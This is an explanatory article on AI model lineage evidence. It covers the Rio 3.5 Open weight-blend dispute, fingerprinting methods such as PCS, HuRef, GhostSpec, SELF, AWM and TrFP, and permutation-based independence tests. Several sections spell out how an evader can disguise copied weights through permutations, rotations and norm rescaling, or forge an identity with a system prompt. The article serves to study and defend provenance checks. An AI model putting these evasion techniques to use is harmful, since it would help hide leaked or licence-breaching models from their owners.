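# Evading and forging evidence of AI model lineage

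## Lineage evidence and the two ways it can mislead

The lineage of an AI model is its relation to the earlier models that its developers built it from. Many models have such ancestors, because training a large language model from scratch is expensive and many companies publish finished models for others to adapt. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how it answers. Anyone who has the files containing the weights can copy them, alter them and upload them under a new name. Lineage evidence is any measurable sign that one model came from another. Developers use it to enforce licences and trace leaks. It can mislead in two ways. A model may show no sign of its real ancestor, or it may appear to descend from a model it was not built from.

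In June 2026 the city of Rio de Janeiro released Rio 3.5 Open, a language model with 397 billion weights, through its municipal computing company, IplanRio. The first documentation listed only one ancestor, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, according to *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026). On June 14 a user named 00INDEX posted a complaint in the public code repository of Nex-AGI, an AI laboratory in Shanghai. The complaint stated that Rio's weights were a number-by-number blend of about 60% Nex-AGI's own model, Nex-N2-Pro, and 40% Qwen. The same ratio appeared in all 60 layers of the network. When the accusers removed the built-in instruction "You are Rio", the model identified itself as Nex, from Nex-AGI, 79% of the time and never as Rio.

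IplanRio confirmed the blend in a corrected model card (the description page published with a model), prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, listed under the city's account name on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In the card, IplanRio names both parents, apologises, and says staff mistakenly uploaded the blended version instead of a final version trained further on the outputs of an unnamed stronger model. Both parents' licences allow this kind of reuse, so the dispute was over credit. Meanwhile, the original account of Rio's ancestry had spread. The hosting company FriendliAI reproduces the original card on its page *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, which lists Qwen as the base and Rio as a fine-tune of it. Because such declarations can be wrong, people also measure lineage.

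### Parents by weights and parents by outputs

A model can have two kinds of lineage. It has lineage by weights when its developer started from another model's stored numbers. It has lineage by outputs when its developer trained it on another model's answers or output probabilities. This training is called distillation, and the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, while the model that learns from them is the student. According to IplanRio, the final Rio has two parents by weights and a third by outputs.

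The best-known examples of mixed parentage come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which took existing models, several of them from the Qwen family, and trained them on answers written by its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen-based models descend from Qwen by weights and from R1 by outputs, so the question "is this a copy of DeepSeek?" has no single answer. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, tried to identify the weight parent of five models distilled from R1, using a fingerprint based on the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model ranks as most probable. The true base always ranked first or second among the candidates, but its average rank was 1.8, so it came first only once and another model looked closer in the other four cases.

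It is harder to support a claim that a model was trained on another model's outputs than a claim that its weights were copied, because the student's weights need not contain any copy of the teacher's. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence when the US claimed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, involved distillation. In the Rio case, anyone could download three sets of weights and check the claim with arithmetic.

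A derived model has the claimed lineage, whichever of the two kinds that is, and an independent model lacks it. The accuser makes the claim, the suspect is the party whose model is in question, and the verifier runs or judges the test. Nex-AGI was both accuser and verifier.

### Four kinds of signal

A weight signal comes directly from the stored parameters, so the verifier needs the weight files of both models. Comparing the raw weights is sometimes enough, as with Rio, but most methods first derive more robust features from them. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one method that computes quantities unaffected by the order of the weights, and another that compares layer-by-layer statistics of the attention matrices (the parts of the network that relate words to one another).

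A representation signal comes from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces while it processes an input. The verifier feeds the same sentences to both models and records the activations at some layer, which requires access to the inside of each model. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with one row per sentence. Their columns rarely correspond, because position 12 in one model has no fixed counterpart in the other. For that reason, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) explains, these methods commonly use centered kernel alignment, or CKA, a score of how similarly two matrices arrange the same items. In its simplest version, after subtracting each column's mean,

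CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ · ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when one matrix is just a rotated or rescaled version of the other.

A behavioural signal uses only a model's answers or output probabilities, so the verifier can collect it through an API, the paid query service through which most companies sell access to their models. *SetPrint* (2026), for example, collects 200 answers per model. It takes four programming questions, makes four damaged copies of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words, and draws ten answers to every version, including the originals. It then compares how the typos shift the two models' answers. *Stemma* (2026) instead sorts answers into a finite set of decisions, so that differences in wording alone don't affect the comparison.

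The fourth kind is the planted fingerprint, a secret behaviour that the owner trains into a model before release and later checks for with ordinary queries. In one scheme that *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) uses for comparison, the owner plants 1,024 questions with odd fixed answers. For example, the model must answer "What is the official language of Germany?" with "Deutsch". An unrelated model would rarely match many of these answers by chance. Because the owner must plant the fingerprint in advance, this method doesn't work for a model that is already out.

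Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for traits a model already has and call planted marks "watermarks", while Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, call both fingerprints. The terms for access are more consistent. "White-box" means the verifier has the weights, "black-box" means it can only send queries, and "grey-box" covers partial access, such as seeing the probability of each possible next word.

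### What each modification does to the weights

Almost nobody republishes a model untouched. The common changes differ a good deal in how much of the parent they leave behind.

| Modification | What the developer does | What remains of the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on a modest set of examples for some task or style | All of them, usually shifted a little |
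| Continued pretraining | Trains the model further on a large body of general text | All of them, usually shifted more |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, often as a weighted average | A share from each parent |
| Unstructured pruning | Sets individual weights to zero | The rest, in their old places |
| Structured pruning | Cuts out whole neurons, attention heads or layers | The rest, in a smaller network |
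| Quantization | Stores each weight with fewer bits | All of them, rounded |
| Reordering | Swaps the positions of neurons together with their connections | All of them, in new places |
| Distillation | Trains a student on a teacher's outputs | None of the teacher's |

Unlike the others, reordering serves no practical purpose for users. It is function-preserving, meaning it changes the weight files but not the model's outputs.

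Merging models by a simple weighted average leaves an unusually clear trace. If R, N and Q are the values of the same weight in Rio, Nex and Qwen, and R = 0.6N + 0.4Q, then R − Q = 0.6(N − Q), so each of Rio's 397 billion weights differs from Qwen's in the same direction as Nex's does, and by exactly six tenths as much. There is no reason to expect separate training from Qwen to produce this pattern. 00INDEX puts the agreement at thousands of standard deviations and reports that other fine-tunes do not fit such a formula.

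Quantization is the most ordinary change. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 397 billion weights take up about 740 GiB. The page *Rio-3.5-Open-397B GGUF Quants* offers compressed copies of the model, including one of about 308 GiB and another of about 200 GiB. It also carries a notice that the parent model has gone offline, though these copies remain available.

A distilled student does not inherit its teacher's weights. Its starting weights may be random or come from a third model, as with the R1 distillations, so a weight test that finds no link between student and teacher is correct. This makes some published results hard to interpret. LeaFBench, a benchmark that several papers use, includes 149 model instances built on seven base models, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) lists distillation among the modifications it covers, alongside fine-tuning and merging. To interpret a detection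 rate on such a benchmark, a reader needs to know which model counts as the correct parent.

### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

Most lineage tests produce a single score. The usual rule, as stated by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, is to compute a similarity S between the suspect model and its claimed parent, and declare a relation if S reaches a threshold T. (Some methods measure distance instead, so a low score counts as a match.) For planted fingerprints, the score is the share of secret queries that return the secret answer, and the tester must decide what share is enough and what counts as the answer. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe matching rules that range from requiring the reply to begin with the exact secret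 text to accepting a keyword anywhere in it. Stricter rules produce fewer false matches but are easier to evade.

For any threshold T, the true positive rate is the share of derived models that the test flags, and the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that it flags. Lowering T raises both rates.

An average similarity hides this trade-off. Suppose derived models average 0.9 and independent ones 0.5, but a few independent models score 0.95. Any threshold high enough to clear those few would also clear most of the derived models. Papers often report AUC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen derived pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. AUC is better than an average, but it pools every possible threshold, including ones too lax for anyone to base an accusation on.

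The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is the share of derived models a test catches when its threshold is strict enough to flag at most one independent model in a hundred. Methods with nearly the same AUC can differ substantially on this measure. In a comparison on 65 models in *SELF* (2025), two methods that read weights had AUCs of 0.987 for the older HuRef-ICS and 0.986 for the paper's own method. At a 1% false positive rate, HuRef-ICS caught 88.8% of derived models and the paper's method caught 97.9%.

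Even a 1% false positive rate is not a strict standard if a positive result leads to a public accusation of copying. Suppose a verifier screens 1,000 models on a sharing site, ten of which derive from the accuser's model. A test that catches nearly all ten will also flag about ten of the other 990, so about half of its accusations will be false. At a 5% false positive rate, it would flag about 50 unrelated models. The same test result is much stronger evidence when the verifier tests a single model because other evidence already suggested copying.

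The 1% allowance also depends on which models were tested. *SetPrint* uses 13 source models and 149 targets, which makes 1,937 pairs, and 1% of those is fewer than 20. The pairs reuse the same models, so one unusual family could account for the whole allowance. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) objects more generally that thresholds chosen by experiment carry no statistical guarantee. It makes the same objection to methods that pick the most similar candidate. Those methods also name a parent even when the true one is missing from the list. Performance on one population of models is also weak evidence of performance on another. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that white-box methods designed for text models were much worse at identifying models that also handle images.

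### Accident and intent

Both errors can happen by accident. A developer who fine-tunes a model on medical records and quantizes it for a cheap server may remove a signal without knowing that it existed. Evasion is deliberately making a derived model fail the test by changing its weights or its answers. It can involve the same operations as ordinary development; pruning, for example, can save memory or hide a model's origin. But an evader who knows the test can choose the change that hurts it most, which is called an adaptive attack. Nasery and colleagues complain that developers of fingerprints have mostly tested against harmless changes, such as a little fine-tuning or a new system prompt (a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's question). Their own attacker has the weights, knows how the fingerprinting method works and lacks only the secret queries. The attacker also runs the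 server, and so can alter any answer before the verifier sees it. A fingerprint's survival under ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that it would survive this kind of attack.

False matches divide in the same way. Some are accidental and arise because models were trained on the same data. Wu and colleagues found that models trained independently on identical data scored 0.48 on their raw similarity measure, higher than the 0.39 for fine-tunes of a shared base. Pairs with no documented relation scored 0.22. Correcting for shared vocabulary lowered the first two figures to 0.35 and 0.33, which narrowed the gap but still left the independently trained models with the higher score.

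Forging, or false attribution, is making an independent model pass a lineage test as if it were derived from another. Sometimes a prompt is enough. Liu and colleagues' list of attacks includes prompts that tell one model to imitate another, and a model's statements about its own name are among the easiest things to imitate. Just as the instruction "You are Rio" was enough to hide the name Nex, the instruction "You are Nex" could make an unrelated model call itself Nex. The 79% figure alone would have been weak grounds for an accusation, and the case rested mainly on the weights.

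Shang and colleagues study a related fraud in which the accuser commits the forgery. The accuser takes a close relative of someone else's model, such as its grandparent, and presents it as his own work and as the model's direct parent. A plain similarity score is of little use here, because the two models really are similar, and because similarity is symmetric and cannot show which came first. Shang and colleagues' proposed defence assumes that the hosting platform keeps the parent's records, including its starting weights, out of the accuser's reach. Without such dated records, an accuser could build the "parent" after seeing the child.

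### Who gains

When a claim of lineage is true, the suspect gains from evading detection. Xu and colleagues describe two typical situations. The first is a leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. Anyone who redistributes or sells such a model has strong reason to disguise it. The second is breach of an open licence, which lets anyone take the weights but sets conditions such as attribution or non-commercial use. Llama3-V's makers, for example, withdrew it in 2024 after admitting that they had not credited the model it came from.

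An accuser gains from a match, whether or not it is true, because it may bring credit, a legal claim or attention. Nex-AGI, for example, jokingly thanked the city of Rio for validating its benchmark results. Shang and colleagues therefore put the burden of proof on the claimant and have a trusted authority judge the claim. In their scheme, the owner starts with black-box comparisons and, once suspicion is strong enough, requests the suspect model's weights through legal channels. That order makes sense, but the first and most public stage of a dispute may then rest on behaviour alone.

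*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) examines how a supplier who sells access to an expensive model but secretly runs a cheaper one might spoof the fingerprints that customers check. This reverses the usual roles, because the supplier wants a match and the customer suspects there should not be one. Existing audits compare the distribution of the service's answers with that of the genuine model and look for a statistically significant difference. A lineage test can be too lenient for this purpose, because a heavily quantized copy of the advertised model is derived from it and should pass, even though the customer paid for the full version.

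## Mathematical results: weight changes that leave behaviour intact

The easiest way to disguise a copied model is to rewrite its weight files without changing what the model does. Some of what a weight file contains, such as the order of its neurons, has no effect on the outputs, so many different sets of weights compute the same function. Anyone can turn one set into another with simple arithmetic and no training. A test that compares two files number by number will miss such a copy. A better test compares quantities that these changes can't alter, and algebra can show which changes leave a given quantity the same.

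### Swapping two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output. One hidden unit has input weights (3, 1) and output weight 2. The other has input weights (−1, 3) and output weight 5. If σ is the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted input, the network computes

y = 2σ(3x₁ + x₂) + 5σ(−x₁ + 3x₂).

Swapping the two units only reverses the order of the sum, so y stays the same for every input, but the weight file changes. Written as one list, the weights go from (3, 1, −1, 3, 2, 5) to (−1, 3, 3, 1, 5, 2). The cosine between two lists is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Here the dot product is −3 + 3 − 3 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 20 and each list has a squared length of 49, so the cosine is 20/49, or about 0.41, compared with 1 for an unchanged copy.

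Two units allow only one swap, but a layer with 1,000 units has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. In a large layer where positive and negative weights roughly balance, a random reordering pushes the cosine close to zero, as it would be for an unrelated model. An evader can also rescale the weights without changing the output. If σ is the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the evader can triple a unit's input weights and divide its output weight by three.

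In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from this direct comparison. They treat all of a model's weights as one long vector and observe that its direction barely changes during later training. In their conference slides, they call the cosine between two such vectors parameter cosine similarity (PCS) and show that it is almost zero between independently trained models. PCS is therefore a sensible test for a model that nobody has disguised. When they trained a model to move its direction away from the base model's, its abilities quickly deteriorated, but reordering the units changes the direction without reducing quality.

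### The same changes in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the hidden state, written below as a row vector h. Each layer contains an attention block, which draws in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block computes something from h and adds the result to h.

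The feed-forward block is a larger version of the toy network:

FFN(h) = σ(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

Let P be a permutation matrix, so multiplying a list by P reorders it. Suppose we replace W₁ with W₁P, b₁ with b₁P and W₂ with PᵀW₂. Because σ acts on each number separately, σ(zP) = σ(z)P. PPᵀ is the identity matrix, so the output stays the same.

In the attention block, each token gets a query, hW_Q, and a key, hW_K. The score that determines how much token i draws on token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key:

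score(i, j) = hᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ hⱼᵀ.

If U is a rotation, then UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so replacing W_Q with W_QU and W_K with W_KU leaves every attention score unchanged. In this simple form of attention, the evader can use any invertible matrix C instead of a rotation, replacing W_Q with W_QC and W_Kᵀ with C⁻¹W_Kᵀ. The same method works on the two remaining attention matrices, W_V and W_O, which determine what information a token passes on, because they enter the calculation only as the product W_VW_O.

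The evader can also change the coordinates of the hidden state itself, replacing h with c·hPD. P reorders the coordinates, D flips the signs of some, and the number c rescales them all. To compensate, every matrix W that reads the hidden state becomes c⁻¹(PD)ᵀW, and every matrix that writes to it becomes c·WPD. The embedding table E, which holds the starting hidden state for each token in the vocabulary, becomes c·EPD. Every block adds its output to the same hidden state, so c, P and D must be the same throughout the network. The order of the feed-forward units and the rotation of the queries and keys can differ from layer to layer.

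### What RMSNorm and rotary position encoding permit

Real transformers contain two further components that narrow the evader's choices. Before each block reads h, most recent models normalise it with RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by the typical size of the whole list:

RMSNorm(h)ₖ = ωₖhₖ / √(mean of all hⱼ² + ε),

where the ωₖ are learned weights, one per coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A mean of squares doesn't depend on the order or the signs of the numbers.

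Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) formalise this as a theorem in *AWM*. For any nonzero c, any permutation P and any sign matrix D, the change from h to c·hPD passes through RMSNorm intact if the evader multiplies ε by c² and reorders and rescales the ωₖ to match. A general rotation U of the hidden state passes only if Uᵀdiag(ω)U is diagonal, where diag(ω) is the diagonal matrix of the norm's weights. Most rotations violate this condition when the weights differ.

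The other constraint comes from rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which tells the model where each token stands. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Suppose the evader first rotates one pair by an extra angle ψ in both the query q and the key k. With R(a) for a rotation by angle a and θ for the pair's angle per position, the pair's contribution to the score is

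q R(ψ)R(iθ) R(jθ)ᵀR(ψ)ᵀ kᵀ = q R((i − j)θ) kᵀ.

The extra angle cancels, because rotations within one plane can happen in any order. A rotation that mixes different pairs generally would not cancel. The second AWM theorem therefore sorts the changes to W_Q and W_K into two types: those that undo the change to the hidden state, and rotations U that leave RoPE's results alone. Together they give

W_Q → c⁻¹(PD)ᵀW_Q U + error,

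and the same for W_K. The error term absorbs everything that later training, pruning or other development did to the weights.

These theorems rest on assumptions about what the evader wants to keep. Zeng and colleagues assume that the disguised model's outputs are similar or identical to the original's, since the point of copying is to reuse its performance. They also assume that the change to the hidden state leaves the attention scores unchanged, which is a stronger condition because a model could in principle produce the same outputs with different scores. Finally, they exclude changes that mix the embeddings of different tokens, reasoning that later steps could hardly undo the mixing.

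The two-part list is also incomplete, even under those assumptions. The proof shows that the listed changes work, but not that they are the only ones that do. For example, an evader can double one pair of query coordinates and halve the matching pair of key coordinates. RoPE only rotates each pair, so the two factors cancel and the score stays the same, even though the evader's change is not a rotation.

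RMSNorm allows a wider range of changes. Its output goes straight into the matrices that read it, so an evader can multiply row k of each matrix by the norm's weight ωₖ and then set ωₖ to 1 without changing the model's output. Once all the norm's weights equal 1, Uᵀdiag(ω)U is diagonal for every rotation U, so the evader can rotate the whole hidden state freely. The evader can also rescale individual rows, for example by multiplying ωₖ by ten and dividing row k of each matrix by ten.

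### Products in which the change cancels

HuRef's answer to reordering is to multiply matrices together so that the evader's change meets its own inverse. The verifier picks a set of tokens and takes their rows from the embedding table, giving a smaller matrix X. There are three invariant terms for each layer:

X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ, X W_V W_O Xᵀ and X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ.

To see the cancellation, apply a permutation P to the hidden state and an invertible C to the queries and keys. The query-key term becomes

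(XP)(PᵀW_Q C)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ.

The feed-forward term works the same way. It uses the product W₁W₂, which the network itself never computes because it applies σ between the two matrices. The product is useful because reordering the units does not change it. Each term has one row and one column per chosen token, whatever the size of the model. The similarity score, ICS, is the cosine between two models' invariant terms.

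Publishing these terms would leak information. For instance, their rank (the number of independent rows) can reveal the size of the hidden state. Zeng and colleagues instead use one neural network to compress the terms into a short vector and another to turn that vector into a picture of a dog, so that models with the same base should yield similar dogs. A cryptographic proof lets outsiders check that the owner followed the procedure without seeing the weights. The pictures add a source of error that the algebra doesn't have. According to the slides, the image generator sometimes draws similar dogs for unrelated models, or different dogs for close relatives, so the ICS number is better evidence in a dispute.

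### Singular values

HuRef needs the embedding rows to cancel the permutation of the hidden state. Without them, C cancels from the product W_QW_Kᵀ but P does not, leaving PᵀW_QW_KᵀP. Two other methods remove P by keeping only the product's singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. Reordering the coordinates, flipping their signs or rotating them changes those directions but not the factors.

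*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes GhostSpec, a method that takes the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O in every layer. It keeps the largest ones and rescales them to run from 0 to 1, which removes the effect of a constant such as c. It then measures the mean squared difference between the two models' lists. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm matches the layers in order, minimising the total difference plus a penalty for each skipped layer. A second version of the score compares only how the average singular value rises and falls from layer to layer.

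To test the method, Wang and colleagues disguised Llama-2-7B by permuting its feed-forward units and by rotating and rescaling its attention matrices. PCS fell to 0.5970 on the copy labelled "scaled" and 0.3863 on the one labelled "permuted". The GhostSpec score based on layer-to-layer trends was 1.0000 for both copies, and the score based on squared differences was 0.9761. The 0.9761 doesn't indicate damage, because the formula that converts distances into similarities gives slightly less than 1 even at a distance of zero.

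*SELF* uses the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ as well and adds the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a square matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. In W_QᵀW_K, the permutation of the hidden state cancels in the middle, and C survives on the outside:

(PW_QC)ᵀ(PW_KC⁻ᵀ) = Cᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)C⁻ᵀ.

Multiplying a matrix by Cᵀ on one side and the inverse of Cᵀ on the other never changes the matrix's eigenvalues. SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all, and adds up the differences between two models. A sum below 24 counts as a match.

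The experiment used OPT-1.3B, a small model that does not use RoPE, so any invertible C can disguise its weights without changing its behaviour. Permuting the hidden state changed the entries of the query matrices by a total of about 2.7 million, but changed the model's raw scores for possible next words by less than 0.0001. The SELF distance was 0.0049 after the permutation and 0.0259 after random invertible changes to the first eight layers. Both distances are negligible against a threshold of 24.

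Simpler statistics resist some changes but not others. Xu and colleagues describe a method that records the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix, which reordering the weights can't change. But in an ordinary attention block, an evader can double W_Q and halve W_K in every other layer, which changes the pattern of standard deviations without changing the outputs. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the singular values of a single feed-forward matrix, the gate. Reordering the matrix's rows or columns doesn't change these values, but not every architecture has a gate matrix.

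GhostSpec and SELF are vulnerable to the unequal rescaling that RMSNorm allows. Their formulas use W_Q and W_K as stored in the file, without the norm's weights, so moving a factor of ten from a matrix row into the norm changes the singular values but not the model's behaviour. The verifier can easily fix this by multiplying the norm's weights into the matrices that follow it, for both models, before computing the products. Then even an arbitrary rotation of the hidden state leaves the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ unchanged.

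### Solving for the permutation, then applying CKA

AWM instead recovers the permutation the evader used and undoes it. It can do this because each row of the embedding table belongs to a known token. If two models share part of their vocabulary, the verifier can line up the rows for the shared tokens and then match the columns of one table to those of the other.

The verifier computes the cosine between every column of the suspect's table and every column of the original's. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the largest sum of absolute cosines. This matching gives P, and the signs of the matched cosines give D. The verifier can ignore the constant c because cosine does not depend on scale. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the method remained effective with only about 100 shared tokens.

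The rotations U of the queries and keys remain. Solving for them would mean estimating a large matrix for every layer, so AWM uses CKA, the previous section's measure of how similarly two matrices X and Y arrange the same items. CKA ignores rotations and rescaling. Replacing X with c·XU, where U is a rotation, multiplies both ‖XᵀY‖² in the numerator and ‖XᵀX‖ in the denominator by c², which cancels. U has no effect because a rotation leaves the sum of a matrix's squared entries unchanged. For example, rotating the points (3, 1) and (−1, 3) by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−3, −1). The coordinates change, but the points' distances from the origin and the right angle between them stay the same.

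CKA pairs each row of X with the same-numbered row of Y, so reordering the rows of only one matrix can change the result. In AWM, the rows are the coordinates of the hidden state, which the evader can reorder, so the verifier has to find the permutation first. When a verifier uses CKA on a representation signal, the rows are test sentences in an order the verifier chose. The evader's permutation then reorders only the columns, which does not affect CKA, so the verifier does not need to find it.

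AWM applies the recovered P and D to W_Q and W_K, computes CKA for each matrix in each layer and averages the results. It uses a corrected version of CKA because the standard version overstates similarity for matrices with few rows and many columns. On five models, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, Zeng and colleagues report 100% similarity after permutation, sign flips, constant scaling and orthogonal transformation (a rotation, possibly with a reflection).

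The tests cover only the changes listed in their theorems. CKA ignores a common scale factor but not unequal ones, so doubling some query pairs and halving the matching key pairs would lower the score. Freely rotating the hidden state would be worse, because it mixes all the columns of the embedding table and leaves no one-to-one matching for the Hungarian algorithm to find. How far the score would fall in practice depends on how drastic the change is.

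### Measuring how far the hidden state moves

All these methods read the weight files. TrFP, the method proposed in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, runs the model instead and so uses a representation signal. The verifier feeds 200 private test texts to both models and records the hidden state of the last token after every layer. Write h⁽ˡ⁾ for the state after l layers. The layer's movement is d⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁾, and TrFP keeps three numbers for each text and layer:

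- the relative size of the movement, ‖d⁽ˡ⁾‖ / ‖h⁽ˡ⁾‖;
- the change in that relative size since the previous layer;
- the total distance from the start, ‖h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽⁰⁾‖.

Permutation doesn't change these numbers. Reordering the feed-forward units, or making a function-preserving change inside the attention block, leaves the block's output unchanged, so the hidden states stay the same. Reordering the hidden state turns d into dP, which has the same length. For example, movements of (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5.

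The paper proves invariance only for permutations, but the argument extends to sign flips and to any rotation of the hidden state, including the free rotations that break AWM's matching step. A constant c would stretch the total distance, but TrFP removes this effect by standardising each of the three quantities before comparing models. The final score is an average cosine between the two models' standardised numbers, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as a match.

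### The permutation experiment

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* also includes the most direct comparison of these signals under reordering. It permutes the feed-forward units, attention weights and hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately and then together, with three random seeds each, and compares each permuted copy with its original.

| What changed | PCS, Qwen2.5-7B | PCS, Llama-3.1-8B | TrFP, Qwen2.5-7B | TrFP, Llama-3.1-8B |
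|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Attention weights | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Hidden state | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| All three | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

HuRef's ICS was 1.0000 in all eight cases. REEF, which applies CKA to hidden states, scored at least 0.9998 each time. TrFP's small shortfall from 1 is consistent with rounding. The models ran at 16-bit precision, where adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the sum.

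Permuting only the feed-forward units keeps PCS higher because the attention weights and embeddings stay in place and still match. Qwen's score of 0.47 after a permutation of the hidden state is harder to explain. It may be because Qwen2.5 adds constant offsets to its queries and keys, which stay in place when the hidden state is reordered. When the experiment permuted everything, direct comparison gave scores that a verifier would normally read as no relation, even though the models were functionally the same.

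The paper's proof treats attention without RoPE, and so allows any reordering of the query and key coordinates, but both models tested in this experiment use RoPE. The paper states that the experiment permuted all "permutable units" but does not define them in detail. The near-perfect REEF scores suggest that the permutations preserved the models' internal behaviour, as they should. The table compares each model only with a copy of itself, so it measures only resistance to disguise. A test that returned 1 for every pair of models would also score perfectly, and REEF does give high scores to many unrelated models.

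### Where exactness stops

All of these guarantees cover changes that leave the function exactly the same. Further training alters the function, and the AWM theorems include its effect in the error term but don't bound that term. For example, no permutation changes ICS, but the TrFP paper reports an ICS of only 0.0175 between Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-7B, which Meta made by training Llama-2-7B on another 500 billion tokens.

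*SELF* cites Weyl's inequality, by which adding a matrix Δ to M moves each singular value of M by no more than the largest singular value of Δ. So if fine-tuning barely changes W_QW_Kᵀ, its singular values barely move. The guarantee for eigenvalues is weaker, because the bound on their movement includes a factor that can be very large for some matrices. Neither bound can be used to predict how far a particular training run will move the weights, which has to be measured by experiment.

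Exact invariance still helps when an evader combines methods. If someone fine-tunes a model and then permutes it, an invariant test gives the same score as it would for the fine-tuned model alone. AWM offers weaker assurance because it has to recover the permutation from the embeddings, and training that changes the embeddings enough could make the matching fail.

Changes to the architecture also fall outside the exact results. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers reused the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the network from 32 layers to 48. The two models' lists of weights don't match, so PCS has no natural way to compare them. GhostSpec and AWM address this in practice by matching layers, but no theorem guarantees that they pair the right ones.

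The theorems prove that a model and its disguised copy get the same fingerprint, but they do not prove that two models with the same fingerprint share an ancestor. Infinitely many matrices can share the same singular values, because singular values contain no information about direction. The more kinds of change a fingerprint is unaffected by, the less information it retains for telling independent models apart. Whether it retains enough must be tested, and the result depends on which independent models the verifier compares.

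## Statistical tests with a stated error rate

A similarity score of 0.9 is hard to interpret unless the verifier knows how often independent models score that high. Some tests report a p-value, the probability that an independent model would score at least as high as the suspect. To calculate it, the verifier needs a null hypothesis, a precise statement of what "independent" means. If the p-value is valid and the verifier accuses only when the p-value is 0.01 or less, it will falsely accuse at most 1% of independent models. This limit is reliable only to the extent that the null hypothesis describes the independent models that actually exist.

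### Testing a thousand models at once

Even with a valid 1% error rate, a developer who screens 1,000 unrelated models should expect about ten false matches. If the tests were independent, the chance of flagging none would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match at 1%, the developer flags a model only if its p-value is at most 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001. The expected number of false matches falls from ten to 0.01. The correction works even when the tests overlap, as they do here because they all involve the developer's own model. However, it misses a derived model with a p-value of 0.001, which a single test at the 1% level would catch. Screening a whole site therefore requires a test that can return extremely small p-values.

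### Shuffling the hidden units

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights. The hypothesis doesn't concern training data, so two models trained on the same text count as independent if they began from independent weights. So does a student distilled from the other model, provided it began from its own random weights. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the models are related through their weights.

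The calculation relies on hidden units having no natural order. Before training, every unit in a layer gets its weights from the same random distribution, so units 7 and 900 could just as easily have been swapped. The usual training algorithms treat all units alike, so swapping two units before training gives the same network as swapping them afterwards. Every ordering of the trained units was therefore equally likely, a property called exchangeability. If the second model had its own random start, it is no more likely to match the first model's actual ordering than any other.

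The verifier uses this as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of the two models with their units in the actual order.
2. Shuffle the first model's hidden units at random and measure again, 99 times.
3. Rank the actual score among all 100.

The test measures the similarity between two models, then measures it again after each of 99 random shuffles of the first model's units. If the models are independent, the original order scores highest with probability 1/100. In a fine-tune, each unit still resembles the parent's unit in the same position, so the original order scores higher than every shuffle and the p-value is 0.01. Zhu and colleagues prove that the p-value is exact for any measure of similarity. The proof makes assumptions only about how the first model was initialised and trained, so an accuser who knows this about its own model need not trust the suspect.

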